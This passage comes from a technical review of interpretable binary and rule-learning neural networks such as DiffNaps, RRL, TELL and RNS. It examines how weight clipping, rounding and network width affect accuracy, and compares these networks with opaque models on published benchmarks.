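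The second change comes after training. DiffVersify first extracts patterns with a cut-off, as DiffNaps does, and then looks for patterns that occur together. It builds a table *M* with a row for each case and a column for each pattern. Each entry is the share of the pattern's features that the case has. For example, a patient with fever, cough and fatigue gets 1 for {fever, cough} and 0.5 for {fatigue, headache}.

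Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates *M* by a product *UV* of two smaller tables with no negative entries. *V* has *g* rows, each describing a group of patterns that tend to occur in the same cases, and *U* records how strongly each case belongs to each group. DiffVersify joins the patterns with the largest values in each row of *V* into a longer pattern, which it adds to the list. If many patients have both of the patterns above, the longer pattern is {fever, cough, fatigue, headache}.

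The table below compares the two methods on artificial data, with DiffNaps first and DiffVersify second in each cell. The match score and coverage are defined as before. For the prediction score (weighted F1), each row of data gets the class of its purest pattern, and a score of 1 means every prediction is right.

| Artificial data | Patterns found | Match with planted patterns | Coverage | Prediction score |
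|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying number of features | 18 / 41 | 0.89 / 0.81 | 95% / 99% | 0.88 / 0.89 |
| Varying number of classes | – | 0.59 / 0.66 | 79% / 85% | 0.65 / 0.75 |
| Added 1s | 14 / 17 | 0.65 / 0.73 | 73% / 84% | 0.76 / 0.84 |
| Deleted 1s | 10 / 13 | 0.50 / 0.68 | 38% / 48% | 0.56 / 0.62 |

DiffVersify does better in the three harder tests. In the test that varies the number of features, it finds about twice as many patterns as were planted, and the match gets worse. Chataing and colleagues also helped it by setting *g* to the true number of planted patterns, which an analyst with real data would not know.

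The paper describes DiffVersify's coverage as nearly perfect at every noise level, but reports only 48% coverage when 1s are deleted. That figure is low partly because of how coverage is measured, since with 30% of the 1s missing, only 3% of the rows with a planted ten-feature pattern still contain all ten features.

On real data, Chataing and colleagues also tested a version with the penalty but without the factorisation. For tumour and healthy breast tissue, here with 1,976 genes, it returned 2,675 patterns on average and had a prediction score of 0.63, compared with 183 patterns and 0.55 for DiffNaps. Adding the factorisation raised the score to 0.79, with 2,875 patterns. But the scores varied so much between the five runs (the standard deviations were 0.21 to 0.28) that neither increase is convincing. For heart disease, DiffNaps scored highest, at 0.71 compared with 0.68 and 0.69 for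 the other two versions.

The factorisation seems to add *g* patterns for each class, and the analyst chooses *g* in advance. For breast tissue, with two classes and a *g* of 100, the list grew by 200. For the four subtypes of breast cancer, *g* was 500 and the list grew by 2,000. For the 41 diseases, *g* was 15 and the list grew by 615. A longer list from DiffVersify is therefore not in itself evidence that the data contain more patterns.

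Chataing and colleagues suggest shortening the list of patterns by sorting them by coverage and keeping them from the top until every row has at least one. They track the scores as they keep more patterns. This is the closest any of the three papers comes to a curve of accuracy against width. For tumour and healthy breast tissue, about 100 of the nearly 2,900 patterns are enough for satisfactory scores. But all these patterns come from one wide network, and a network trained with only 100 units might have found better or worse ones.

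### Adding one unit at a time

Leblanc and Germain's *Binary Greedy Network* starts with a single hidden unit and adds more. It predicts numbers rather than classes, and each unit has continuous weights on up to two features, so the units are thresholds such as "income above $28,200" rather than patterns. But the same question of how many on-off units a readable network needs still applies.

Each new unit corrects the errors that remain. The program first fits a linear regression to these errors to find a combination of features. It then tries every threshold on that combination and keeps the one that best separates cases with high errors from cases with low ones. It sets the unit's output weight and subtracts the unit's contribution from the errors before starting on the next unit. Leblanc and Germain proved that every added unit lowers the error on the training data. The program stops when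 the error on separate validation data has not improved for 100 steps.

Like the search that took the largest block first, a method like this can add a pattern that later ones make superfluous. In the table of four patients, the pattern with all four symptoms becomes superfluous once {fever, cough} and {rash, joint pain} are on the list. The program therefore repeatedly removes units at random and fits replacements, keeping those that lower the training error. It can also add a second and a third layer.

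Leblanc and Germain compared it with five other ways of training networks with binary weights or activations, using 100, 500 or 1,000 units per layer and up to three layers. The table shows the lowest error among the five. All errors are mean squared errors on test data, and width refers to the widest layer.

| Data | Greedy network: width (layers) | Error | Best rival: width (layers) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
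| Bike rentals | 259 (2) | 3,574 | 1,000 (2) | 1,712 |
| Diabetes | 6 (1) | 3,756 | 500 (2) | 8,811 |
| House prices | 158 (1) | 0.32 | 100 (2) | 1.65 |
| Chickenpox cases | 3 (1) | 224 | 500 (3) | 214 |
| Istanbul stock exchange | 5 (1) | 2.27 | 1,000 (1) | 1.94 |
| Parking | 1,000 (1) | 6,955 | 1,000 (3) | 11,684 |
| Power plant | 187 (2) | 17.2 | 1,000 (2) | 16.7 |

The narrow losses are the most informative results. A network with three units predicts chickenpox cases with an error only 4% higher than that of a network with layers of up to 500 units. The large wins are less informative because all the rivals did surprisingly badly on some datasets, even though Leblanc and Germain tried dozens of settings for each. On bike rentals, the greedy network had twice the error of its best rival, so a small network is not always enough.

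For house prices, the typical error (root mean squared error) was about $80,000 with five units, $76,000 with seven, $71,000 with eight and $57,000 with 158. The first three figures come from a separate experiment with different random splits, so the comparison is rough and small differences mean little. Going from five units to eight reduced the error by about $3,000 per unit, while the next 150 units reduced it by less than $100 each. On such data, a designer who wants a readable model could reasonably stop adding units early.

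Leblanc and Germain also tried shrinking large networks to the size of the greedy ones. They took the best competing networks on the stock exchange and power plant data, repeatedly removed half of the remaining weights, and retrained after each cut. At the same size, these networks had much higher errors than the greedy ones. This suggests a risk in starting with a wide layer, as BinaPs does, but the evidence is indirect because BinaPs empties its surplus units during training, whereas these networks had learned to depend on weights that the pruning removed.

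### Very small networks for digits

In *Quantization Effects of Artificial Neural Networks for Embedded Edge-Computing Applications*, Aksoy, Bekman and colleagues (2025) measured how small a binary network can get and still recognise handwritten digits. They wanted networks that fit on simple chips, so they counted weights and other parameters rather than units. The networks are convolutional, so they apply the same small detectors all over the image, which saves many parameters but isn't possible with the units of a pattern network.

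| Parameters | Accuracy | Runs that got stuck |
|---|---|---|
| 1,013 | 78.3% | 18% |
| 2,062 | 85.3% | 15% |
| 3,147 | 87.5% | 20% |
| 4,268 | 89.1% | 29% |
| 9,112 | 88.7% | 18% |

A network that fits into about 127 bytes already achieves most of the possible improvement over guessing, which would get 10% right. Chan and colleagues' binary-weight networks got about 99% on the same digits, with 256 units in the last hidden layer alone. Doubling the size of the smallest network adds 7 percentage points, but doubling the one with 4,268 parameters adds nothing.

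Difficulty with optimisation probably limits accuracy in the largest networks. The largest network's accuracy varied about three times as much between runs as that of the next largest, which Aksoy and colleagues take as a sign that the best weights were hard to find in training. The averages also leave out every run that was still below 70% accuracy after ten passes through the data, so a designer who trains a network only once has roughly a one in five chance of getting one that is much worse than the averages suggest.

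## What clipping the weights does to accuracy and to meaning

Gradient steps can push a weight to any value, so after every step DiffNaps clips the weights of the pattern layer and the read-out to the range from 0 to 1. It also lowers any bias above -1 to -1.

These three clips have different purposes. In the pattern layer, each continuous weight is the probability of drawing a 1, so it must lie between 0 and 1. Walter and colleagues give the same reason for clipping the read-out weights, but the read-out uses its continuous weights directly and never draws binary ones. Only their other reason applies there, that weights between 0 and 1 make a pattern's contribution to a class easier to interpret. The cap on the bias prevents any unit from firing on fewer than two features.

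### How a minimum weight keeps units alive

BinaPs clips the weights of its pattern layer to a slightly narrower range, from 1/*m* to 1, where *m* is the number of features. Fischer and Vreeken chose this minimum to keep units from becoming permanently inactive. A unit whose weights are all 0 never draws a feature and never fires. Its gradient is also 0, because the program multiplies one part by the unit's continuous weights and the other by its output, both of which are 0, so no later data could change its weights. With the minimum, even a unit whose weights are all 1/*m* draws one feature per step on average, so it sometimes draws the two it needs to fire.

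The minimum also adds noise to patterns that a unit has already learned. With 100 features, a unit that has learned {fever, cough, fatigue} perfectly still draws at least one of the other 97 features in 62% of steps. The extra features disappear at extraction, because a weight of 0.01 is far below any sensible cut-off. DiffNaps allows weights of exactly 0, which avoids the noise, but units can then die. The 1/*m* offset prevents its penalties from making a unit die, but the reconstruction error still could.

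### What the pattern layer cannot detect

Since the pattern layer has no negative weights, an additional feature can never switch a unit off. A unit that fires for a patient with fever and cough also fires for a patient with fever, cough and a rash. Units can therefore detect that features are present but not that they are absent.

The cap on the bias restricts the units further. If the data have only two features, butter and margarine, a unit can compute only whether a basket contains both. The network then cannot learn "butter or margarine, but not both", which is called exclusive or (XOR). The earlier network for this relation worked only because every shopper also bought bread, which each unit could combine with a spread.

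The table shows the best that three versions of the network can do when butter and margarine are the only products:

| Basket | Correct answer | Bias at most -1 | Bias at most 0 | Bias at most -1, with complement columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | no | tie | tie | no |
| Butter only | yes | tie | yes | yes |
| Margarine only | yes | tie | yes | yes |
| Both | no | no | no | no |

With the usual cap of -1 on the bias, three of the four baskets contain no pattern, so both answers score 0 for them. If the cap were 0, a second unit could fire on either spread and add 0.5 to "yes", while the unit for both spreads adds 1 to "no". Only the empty basket would then remain tied. The cap therefore causes two of the three ties, and the network's inability to detect absence causes the third.

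A complement column has a 1 wherever the original column has a 0. With columns for "no butter" and "no margarine", the network can use {butter, no margarine} and {margarine, no butter} as patterns for "yes", and {butter, margarine} and {no butter, no margarine} as patterns for "no". Every basket contains exactly one of these four patterns, so the network classifies every basket correctly. Ragno, Plantevit and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Explainable Logic Layers*, suggest the same fix for a related network.

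Complement columns double the size of the data. They also raise its density to exactly one half, because each feature and its complement together have one 1 in every row. By the rule derived earlier, adding a feature to a pattern lowers the reconstruction error if the feature occurs in more than half of the rows on which the unit fires, unless another pattern already accounts for it. If only 5% of the original entries are 1, the average complement is 1 in 95% of rows, so it meets this condition for almost any pattern. A pattern might therefore list fever and cough followed by dozens of absent symptoms, although the penalty on long patterns makes this less likely.

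Complements can also get around the cap on the bias. A unit with {fever, no fever, cough} and a bias of -1 always counts one of the first two features, which cancels the bias, so it fires exactly when the patient has a cough. A unit with {fever, no fever, cough, no cough} fires for everyone, and the read-out could use it as the constant term that DiffNaps lacks. No patient could match either list if it were read as an AND. The reconstruction error discourages such units, because the decoder adds at least one false 1 whenever they fire.

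The interval units of Diop and Plantevit don't need complements, because a range can be limited to a feature's low values. A unit can, for example, require a normal temperature.

### Clipped class weights can still pick any class

The clip on the read-out looks severe, since it rules out negative weights and large ones. But it does not limit which class can win. Any read-out with unrestricted weights and no constant terms has a clipped counterpart that ranks the classes in the same order for every patient. Let *wₖⱼ* be the weight of pattern *j* for class *k*. The conversion takes two steps:

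1. For each pattern, subtract its smallest class weight from all its class weights. For any patient, this lowers every class's score by the same amount, namely the sum of the numbers subtracted for the patterns the patient has. The differences between the classes stay the same, and no weight is negative any more.
2. Divide all the weights by the largest one that remains. This divides every score by the same number, so the order stays the same, and all weights now lie between 0 and 1. (If all the weights are already 0, this step is unnecessary.)

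Here is the conversion for two patterns, A and B, and a patient who has both:

| Class | Original weights (A, B) | Score | After subtracting | Score | After dividing by 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 2, -1 | 1 | 4, 0 | 4 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Dengue | -1, 3 | 2 | 1, 4 | 5 | 0.25, 1 | 1.25 |
| Allergy | -2, 0 | -2 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 0.25 | 0.25 |

Dengue ranks first each time, followed by flu and then allergy. Clipping therefore doesn't limit the accuracy the network can reach, but it does limit the network's confidence. The probability of dengue is 72% with the original weights and after the subtraction, but only 47% after the division.

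### The limit on confidence

If a patient has *a* patterns, each class scores at least 0 and at most *a*. With *K* classes, the probability of the most likely class is therefore at most

*eᵃ* / (*eᵃ* + *K* - 1)

| Patterns present | 2 classes | 4 classes | 41 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 48% | 6% |
| 3 | 95% | 87% | 33% |
| 5 | 99% | 98% | 79% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 96% |

A diagnosis can be clear even when its probability is low. With three patterns and 41 diseases, the network may give the right disease a probability of 33% and each of the others less than 2%. The 33% does not mean that the diagnosis is wrong two times out of three.

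The limit also affects training, because the classification error can't reach 0 if the true class can never get a probability of 100%, even when every diagnosis is right. The error is at least 0.31 for a patient with one pattern when there are two classes, and at least 1.1 for a patient with three patterns when there are 41. Once the class weights reach their limits, the network can reduce this error further only by making more patterns present. With two classes, a second copy of a pattern can raise the true class's probability from 73% to 88%. An unrestricted read-out could do the same by doubling one weight. The copy causes no reconstruction errors, because the decoder outputs 1 for a feature whether one or several of the patterns present contain it. The clip may therefore encourage redundant patterns, which could be one reason DiffNaps returned 838 patterns for the 41 diseases, though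 Walter and colleagues did not test this.

Limited confidence can even reduce accuracy, because training minimises the classification error, which is not the same as the number of wrong diagnoses. Suppose 100 patients all have patterns A and C. Ninety of them have flu. The other ten have dengue and also have pattern B. The table compares three read-outs, in which all weights not shown are 0:

| Read-out | Weight of A and of C for flu | Weight of B for dengue | Correct diagnoses | Classification error |
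|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped, every diagnosis correct | 0.45 | 1 | 100 | 37.1 |
| Clipped, lowest possible error | 1 | 1 | 90 | 24.6 |
| Unclipped | 2.5 | 10 | 100 | 0.7 |

Training with the clip leads to the read-out in the middle row, which diagnoses all ten dengue patients with flu. Its larger weights for A and C make predictions for the 90 flu patients more confident, which outweighs the ten mistakes during training. Without the clip, predictions can be confident and correct for both groups. The clip can therefore lead training to a less accurate classifier, even though it doesn't limit which classifiers the network can represent. The network could avoid the mistakes by learning three units for pattern B, which would give dengue a score of 3 against 2 for flu, but the reader would then see the same pattern three times.

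A designer could fix this by multiplying all scores by a constant before the softmax. With a constant of 10, weights of 0.25 for A and C and 1 for B give the same probabilities as the unclipped read-out in the table, and the reader still sees weights between 0 and 1.

All this assumes that the program clips the class weights as the paper describes. Walter and colleagues have released their code, so readers can check this before relying on the probabilities.

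### What a clipped weight means

A weight between 0 and 1 is easy to mistake for a probability or a share of the evidence, although only the differences between a pattern's class weights affect the predicted probabilities. Clipping does not prevent this misreading, but subtracting each pattern's smallest class weight from all its class weights helps. An analyst can do this after training without changing any probability. For example, weights of 0.6 for flu and 0.7 for dengue become 0 and 0.1, so the pattern no longer looks like evidence of flu. With two classes, each pattern then has at most one nonzero weight, which belongs to the class it favours.

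Because weights cannot exceed 1, no pattern can multiply the odds between two classes by more than *e*, or about 2.7, so a pattern the reader overlooks cannot dominate a prediction by itself. But the limit also hides how strong the evidence is. If half of all dengue patients have a certain pattern and only 1% of flu patients do, the pattern on its own should multiply the odds of dengue by 50. Its weight is still at most 1, the same as for a pattern that should multiply the odds by 3. The penalty that pushes weights towards 0 or 1 makes such differences even harder to see.

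### Rules from non-negative weights

Ragno and colleagues have a better reason to forbid negative weights. Their layer, called TELL, can work directly on the input features and has one unit per class. Its weights must be zero or greater, but the bias can be any number. A unit accepts a case if the weights of the features present, plus the bias, add up to more than zero.

A single TELL unit can therefore represent the dengue definition, fever plus at least two of six other signs, with the earlier weights (5 for fever and 1 for each other sign) and a bias of -6.5.

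Because no weight is negative, adding a feature can never make the unit reject a case it would otherwise accept. An analyst can therefore describe the unit exactly by listing only the smallest sets of features that are enough for it to accept a case. For dengue, these are the 15 combinations of fever with two other signs. The unit accepts a case if and only if the case contains at least one of these sets.

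A program finds the sets by adding one feature at a time and stopping as soon as the total is high enough. A unit that requires any five of nine features has 126 smallest sets, and in the worst case the number grows exponentially with the number of features. Ragno and colleagues shorten the search by removing small weights during training and then training the rest further.

The same argument applies to each pattern unit in DiffNaps, whose weights are also non-negative. It does not apply to the DiffNaps read-out, which picks the highest-scoring class, so an additional pattern can change which class is chosen. Ragno and colleagues avoid softmax for this reason and train each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Several units may then output yes for the same case, or none may, so the rules do not always match the layer's final choice of class.

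In a test on artificial data, a case belonged to the class if its first feature was above 0.5 and either its second was above 0.2 or its third was above 0.7. TELL recovered this rule in its best run, with thresholds of 0.48, 0.20 and 0.70. TELL's accuracy averaged 96.8%. One rival network was 99.1% accurate, but the rule extracted from it used only the first feature and was 93% accurate.

The next table gives results for four real datasets. Each cell shows the model's accuracy, then the F1 score for how well the extracted rules agree with its predictions, both in percent. The comparison models are other neural networks with a method for extracting rules.

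| Task | TELL | Most accurate rival network | Decision tree | TELL with weights between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival in intensive care | 79.28 / 96 | 79.16 / 91 | 76.52 / 100 | 79.05 / 94 |
| Type of democracy | 92.50 / 98 | 92.85 / 85 | 84.91 / 100 | 92.03 / 97 |
| Even or odd digit | 99.85 / 100 | 99.90 / 100 | 99.89 / 100 | 99.85 / 83 |
| Bird species | 92.39 / 98 | 92.65 / 95 | 80.59 / 100 | 92.18 / 92 |

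TELL is at most 0.35 points less accurate than the best rival network. In another test, on bird photographs, it replaced the final layer of an image classifier, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 82.3%. The networks in both comparisons differ in several ways, so the results do not show how much of any difference in accuracy comes from forbidding negative weights.

The last column is closer to a test of clipping, since the layer is the same except that a logistic function keeps each weight between 0 and 1. Ragno and colleagues describe the drops in accuracy as notable, but the largest is 0.5 points, about the size of the statistical uncertainty. The effect on the rules is clearer, as their agreement with the predictions fell by 17 points for the digits and by about 2 points for the intensive care data, the only data with binary features.

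Unlike a clip, a logistic function never reaches exactly 0 or 1. Ragno and colleagues also considered keeping negative parameters and treating them as 0 in the computation, but such parameters get no gradient, so they stay negative. The DiffNaps clip avoids this by resetting the stored weight itself to 0, so the next upward update makes it positive.

### Experiments with -1/+1 networks

Clipping was already common in networks with weights of -1 and +1. *BinaryConnect* (2015) clips the continuous weights to the range from -1 to 1, because they could otherwise grow very large without affecting the binary weights. A weight of 50 and a weight of 1 both round to +1, but training would take far longer to make the 50 negative.

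In *Deep neural networks are robust to weight binarization and other non-linear distortions*, Merolla, Appuswamy and colleagues (2016) measured the effect of clipping alone. They trained image networks with continuous weights, both with and without clipping, and rounded the weights only after training. The table gives the error in percent. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, an answer counts as wrong only if the correct class is not among the network's five best guesses.

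| Images | Clip | Continuous weights | Rounded to -1 or +1 | Rounded to -1, 0 or +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | no | 11.35 | 14.92 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR10 | yes | 9.97 | 11.32 | 11.2 |
| ImageNet | no | 28.1 | much higher | much higher |
| ImageNet | yes | 35 | 40.5 | 34.7 |

In both cases, clipping made the networks much less sensitive to rounding. The unclipped CIFAR10 network did no better than guessing after its weights were rounded to three values. This is probably because the largest weight in each layer sets the scale, so a few large weights cause most of the others to round to 0.

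Before rounding, clipping the weights reduced the error on CIFAR10 but raised it by 7 points on ImageNet. Merolla and colleagues suggest that clipping regularises the network, which can prevent overfitting. That would explain why it helped on the smaller dataset. On ImageNet, they stopped training both networks after 20,000 steps, and in later experiments they widened the permitted range during training to reduce the loss.

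Like these networks, the DiffNaps read-out trains with clipped continuous weights that the analyst rounds afterwards, so clipping may make the class lists shown to the reader more faithful to the trained network. The results are less relevant to the pattern layer, which already uses binary weights during training.

Later experiments mostly varied the limits on activations. Binary networks usually pass a gradient through a rounded activation only if the value before rounding lies between -1 and 1. *Learning to Train a Binary Neural Network* (2018) tried limits from 0.1 to 2 on ImageNet and found the best results between 0.5 and 0.75. *PokeBNN* (2021) tried limits from 1 to 6 and also found that the limit markedly affected accuracy.

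Walter and colleagues report no results for DiffNaps with a clip removed, and the main text of Fischer and Vreeken's paper has no such test for BinaPs. The calculations above show how the clips could reduce accuracy, but not how much they do on real data.

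## Measured accuracy against opaque and rule-based models

To measure how much accuracy is lost to transparency, researchers have to train a readable model and an opaque one on the same rows and test both on the same held-out rows. They also have to tune the opaque model as carefully as the readable one, since a badly tuned opaque model makes the readable one look better by comparison. Finally, they have to score the readable model in the rounded form that readers see, or the results will leave out any accuracy lost to rounding.

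The main real-data results for DiffNaps measure how specific its patterns are and how many rows they cover, so they don't show how much accuracy it loses by being interpretable. Better evidence comes from three related networks that also learn readable rules. These networks have no decoder, so their rules have to predict the class but don't have to describe the data. DiffNaps has to do both, so it may be less accurate.

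### The multilayer logical perceptron

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Transparent Classification with Multilayer Logical Perceptrons and Random Binarization*, built a network that alternates between layers of AND units and layers of OR units. The last layer has one OR unit per class, so the network has no weighted read-out. During training the weights are continuous, and an AND unit outputs the product of

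1 - *wᵢ*(1 - *xᵢ*)

over all its inputs *i*. An input of 1 contributes a factor of 1, and an input of 0 contributes 1 - *wᵢ*. With weights of 0 and 1, this is an exact AND.

When a unit's weights lie between 0 and 1, rounding them can completely change its output. Suppose ten features each have a weight of 0.4 and a patient has none of them. The unit outputs 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. Rounding at 0.5 sets all ten weights to 0, which leaves the unit with no conditions, so it outputs 1 for every patient.

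Random binarization is meant to prevent this. The program rounds a random share of the weights and holds them fixed for one pass through the data while it trains the others. It then restores the fixed weights to their unrounded values and picks a new share. The network thus learns to work with rounded weights.

The next table gives macro F1 scores, in percent, averaged over 12 datasets. The F1 score of a class is high only if the model finds most of the class's members and is usually right when it predicts the class. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of these scores, so rare classes count as much as common ones. Boosted trees and random forests are opaque models that combine many decision trees, often hundreds.

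| Model | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Logical perceptron with random binarization, rounded | 86.98 |
| Logical perceptron without it, before rounding | 84.40 |
| Logical perceptron without it, after rounding | 47.31 |
| Decision tree (C4.5) | 84.48 |
| Logistic regression | 74.27 |
| Ordinary neural network | 81.17 |
| Boosted trees | 85.56 |
| Random forest (100 trees) | 86.82 |

Without random binarization, rounding lowers accuracy by 37 points. This is the clearest measurement of accuracy lost to rounding in any of these networks, and it shows that a change in training can remove most of the loss.

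The lead over boosted trees is less reliable because it comes from two datasets, one with only 100 rows. On the other ten, boosted trees average 87.2 and the logical perceptron 85.9. Wang and colleagues measured the rounded network's size in connections rather than rules, and found it close to a decision tree's.

### The Rule-based Representation Learner

*Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents the same group's next network, the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), which is closer in structure to DiffNaps. RRL has one to three logical layers, each with AND units and OR units side by side, followed by a linear read-out with continuous weights. Unlike the DiffNaps read-out, RRL's allows negative weights and has a constant term for each class.

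RRL also converts numbers into bits. For every numerical feature, the program draws 5, 10 or 50 random lower limits and the same number of upper limits. These limits stay fixed, and training only decides which of them the rules use.

Wang and colleagues found that the straight-through estimator did not work for this network, so they devised a method called gradient grafting. The program runs each batch through two versions of the network, one with continuous weights *θ* and one with the same weights rounded at 0.5. If *Ŷ* is the output of the continuous version, *Ȳ* that of the rounded version, *L* the loss and *η* the step size, the update is

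*θ* ← *θ* - *η* · ∂*L*(*Ȳ*)/∂*Ȳ* · ∂*Ŷ*/∂*θ*

Training measures the error with the rounded network and uses the continuous network to determine which weights to change, so it lowers the error of the model that the reader will see.

A second change deals with products of many factors, which quickly become so small that the gradient vanishes. RRL replaces a product *v* with 1/(1 - ln *v*), which shrinks much more slowly. For example, a product of one millionth becomes 0.07.

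The table below gives plain accuracy in percent for ten of the 13 datasets. RRL was at least 97% accurate on the other three, which are small and easy. XGBoost is a widely used program for boosted trees.

| Data | RRL | Conditions per RRL rule | Decision tree (C4.5) | Logistic regression | Ordinary network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 85.7 | 5.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 85.7 | 86.1 |
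| Bank marketing | 90.6 | 3.8 | 89.9 | 90.1 | 90.5 | 90.9 |
| Chess endgames | 82.0 | 7.0 | 79.2 | 36.1 | 77.1 | 85.4 |
| Connect-4 | 87.0 | 12.4 | 76.3 | 75.7 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Printed letters | 95.6 | 5.9 | 88.2 | 72.3 | 92.5 | 96.5 |
| Telescope signals (Magic) | 87.5 | 5.1 | 84.8 | 79.0 | 86.5 | 88.6 |
| Smartphone activity | 98.0 | 6.7 | 94.1 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 99.3 |
| Dota 2 matches | 59.9 | 4.4 | 52.9 | 59.5 | 55.3 | 59.4 |
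| Facebook pages | 90.5 | 38.3 | 82.6 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 88.0 |
| Clothing images | 89.2 | 34.5 | 80.7 | 84.8 | 89.3 | 90.7 |

RRL is on average 0.2 points less accurate than XGBoost across all 13 datasets. Its worst result is on chess endgames, where it trails by 3.4 points. It matches or beats the ordinary network on almost every dataset.

The ranking also depends on the measure. On the bank data, XGBoost is slightly more accurate, but RRL has the higher F1 score (76.3 against 74.7) because it handles the rare class better. Small differences in these tables deserve little weight in any case. With two classes, macro F1 cannot exceed accuracy, yet the paper reports an F1 score of 59.5 and an accuracy of 55.3% for the ordinary network on the Dota 2 data. Either the two figures come from different runs or one of them is wrong.

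#### How much the rivals' tuning matters

*Learning Interpretable Rules for Scalable Data Representation and Classification* (2023), the journal version of the RRL paper, adds a fourth logical layer as an option and applies gradient grafting to each layer separately. It also repeats the comparison with more rivals and a wider search for their settings. Here are the F1 scores on the chess data from all three papers:

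| | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's rule network | 80.2 | 78.8 | 89.7 |
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 71.4 | 80.6 | 88.7 |

Boosted trees' scores rose 17 points in four years on the same dataset. The 2019 rule network beat them by 9 points at the time but would have lost by more than 8 in 2023. On the income data, the ordinary network's score rose from 73.6 to 79.6, which reduced its gap to RRL from 7 points to less than 1. The 2023 comparison is therefore a more reliable measure of how much accuracy is lost by using a transparent model.

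RRL does not trail XGBoost by more than 0.5 points on any of the 14 datasets. It trails the best of the eight opaque models by at most 1.0 point, although choosing the best of eight after seeing the results favours the opaque models. Two of the eight are transformers built for tabular data. The paper concludes that RRL is not significantly more accurate than boosted trees.

#### How many rules this takes

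The accuracy figures come from networks tuned for accuracy, which could have up to 2,048 units per layer in the 2023 version. Both RRL papers plot F1 scores against the number of connections and don't report the number of rules. At a similar size, RRL usually scored higher than the other rule-based models. But the most accurate versions contain many rules with small weights, which slightly correct the classifier's scores. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with the rules that have large weights, but these are only part of the classifier.

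Some networks are small enough to read in full. The 2023 paper prints one with six rules that predicts whether patients with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease. One rule applies to patients with a brain-scan value above 1.222 and an entorhinal cortex volume of at most 3,874 mm³. It adds 0.80 to the score for Alzheimer's and subtracts 0.24 from the score against it. A patient who matches no rule scores 0.40 for Alzheimer's and 0 against because of the constant term.

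This network has an F1 score of 0.87. RRL and XGBoost both average 0.85 on these data, so the six rules seem to predict no worse than XGBoost. But the data cover only 606 patients, and the paper does not give XGBoost's score for the same test patients.

### A network that chooses between AND and OR

*Interpretable Classification via a Rule Network with Selective Logical Operators* (Wei and Zhu, 2024) describes RNS, a network in which each unit learns whether to be an AND or an OR. RNS represents true as +1 and false as -1. An AND unit outputs the minimum of its inputs, and an OR unit outputs the maximum. A switch on each input connection can flip the input's sign, so rules can require a feature to be absent. Units in the second logical layer may connect only to units of the opposite type in the first, so they form either ORs of ANDs or ANDs of ORs.

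The linear read-out multiplies each rule's +1 or -1 by a class weight, so a rule that fails counts against the classes it supports. In Wei and Zhu's loan example, the approval rule holds and has a weight of 0.7 for approval, while the rejection rule fails and has a weight of 0.3, so approval scores 0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4. DiffNaps would ignore the failed rule.

Wei and Zhu train RNS with the straight-through estimator. They argue that the estimator works for RNS because minima and maxima avoid the long products in RRL. When several inputs tie for the minimum or maximum, the program divides the gradient equally among them.

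RNS has the best average rank among 26 models on 13 datasets. This ranking is unreliable, because the table of scores contains errors:

- At least six rivals have exactly the same score for tic-tac-toe as for banknotes.
- The logical perceptron of 2019 scores 95.05 and 91.38 on two datasets where the 2021 RRL paper lists 5.05 and 11.38.
- On the chess data, XGBoost has a score of 80.66, compared with 90.04 in the 2023 RRL paper. RNS scores 81.19.

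RNS's F1 score on smartphone activity also varies within the paper, from 99.49 in the main comparison to 98.37 in a later test of the same network. That difference is larger than most of RNS's leads over the runners-up. Still, on the 11 datasets other than chess and tic-tac-toe, RNS never trails XGBoost by more than 0.6 points, which agrees with the results for RRL.

Another test of RNS is relevant to DiffNaps, whose patterns cannot require a feature to be absent. Without its switches for negation, RNS scored 0.7 points lower on smartphone activity and 0.3 points lower on the bank data. The loss could be larger on purely binary data, because numerical features come with both upper and lower limits, which let a rule require a low value without negation.

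On the smartphone activity data, the score kept improving up to 1,024 units per layer, while on the bank data it peaked at 128. The number of rules is again only a partial guide to readability. Wei and Zhu report an average of fewer than eight conditions per rule, but one printed rule for the bank data joins eight alternatives with almost 30 conditions in total.

### Tsetlin machines

Tsetlin machines learn clauses without gradients. For each clause and each possible condition, such as "fever" or "no rash", the machine keeps a counter. The condition belongs to the clause if its counter is in the upper half of the range. Take a clause that votes for flu:

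- If it matches a flu patient, counters mostly go up for conditions the patient meets and occasionally go down for the others. The clause becomes more specific.
- If it does not match a flu patient, its counters occasionally go down. The clause loses conditions and matches more easily.
- If it matches a patient without flu, counters go up for missing conditions that this patient fails. For a patient with a rash, "no rash" moves towards inclusion, and once it is in, the clause no longer matches such patients.

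Clauses that vote against flu learn in the same way with the patients' roles reversed. The closer the vote is to a target, the fewer clauses the machine updates, so that they don't all learn the same common pattern. To classify a patient, the machine subtracts the votes against each class from the votes for it and picks the class with the highest result.

A Tsetlin machine loses no accuracy to rounding, because its counters determine the clauses exactly. The counters move at random and one step at a time, however, so training can still miss the best clauses and lose a lot of accuracy. On images, the limits of what clauses can express may also reduce accuracy. Clauses about single pixels imitated Chan and colleagues' image networks poorly, although clauses trained directly on the classes might do better.

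### Mining patterns first

An analyst can also first find patterns with a conventional algorithm and then fit a linear model to them. In *Efficient Constrained Pattern Mining Using Dynamic Item Ordering for Explainable Classification*, Iwashita, Takagi and colleagues (2020) look for patterns that are much more common in one class than in the other. They allow negated features and keep only minimal patterns, meaning those that would no longer qualify if any condition were dropped.

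Patterns must be minimal because there are otherwise too many candidates. In a credit dataset with 1,000 rows, 2.4 billion patterns occur in one class and never in the other. A stricter definition that excludes redundant patterns leaves 148,303.

The linear model is a LASSO, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights and so sets many of them to exactly 0. The patterns with nonzero weights form the classifier. This second step is easier than training a pattern network because fitting a LASSO has no bad local solutions. The method's weakness is its first step, which judges each pattern by itself and may discard ones that are useful only in combination.

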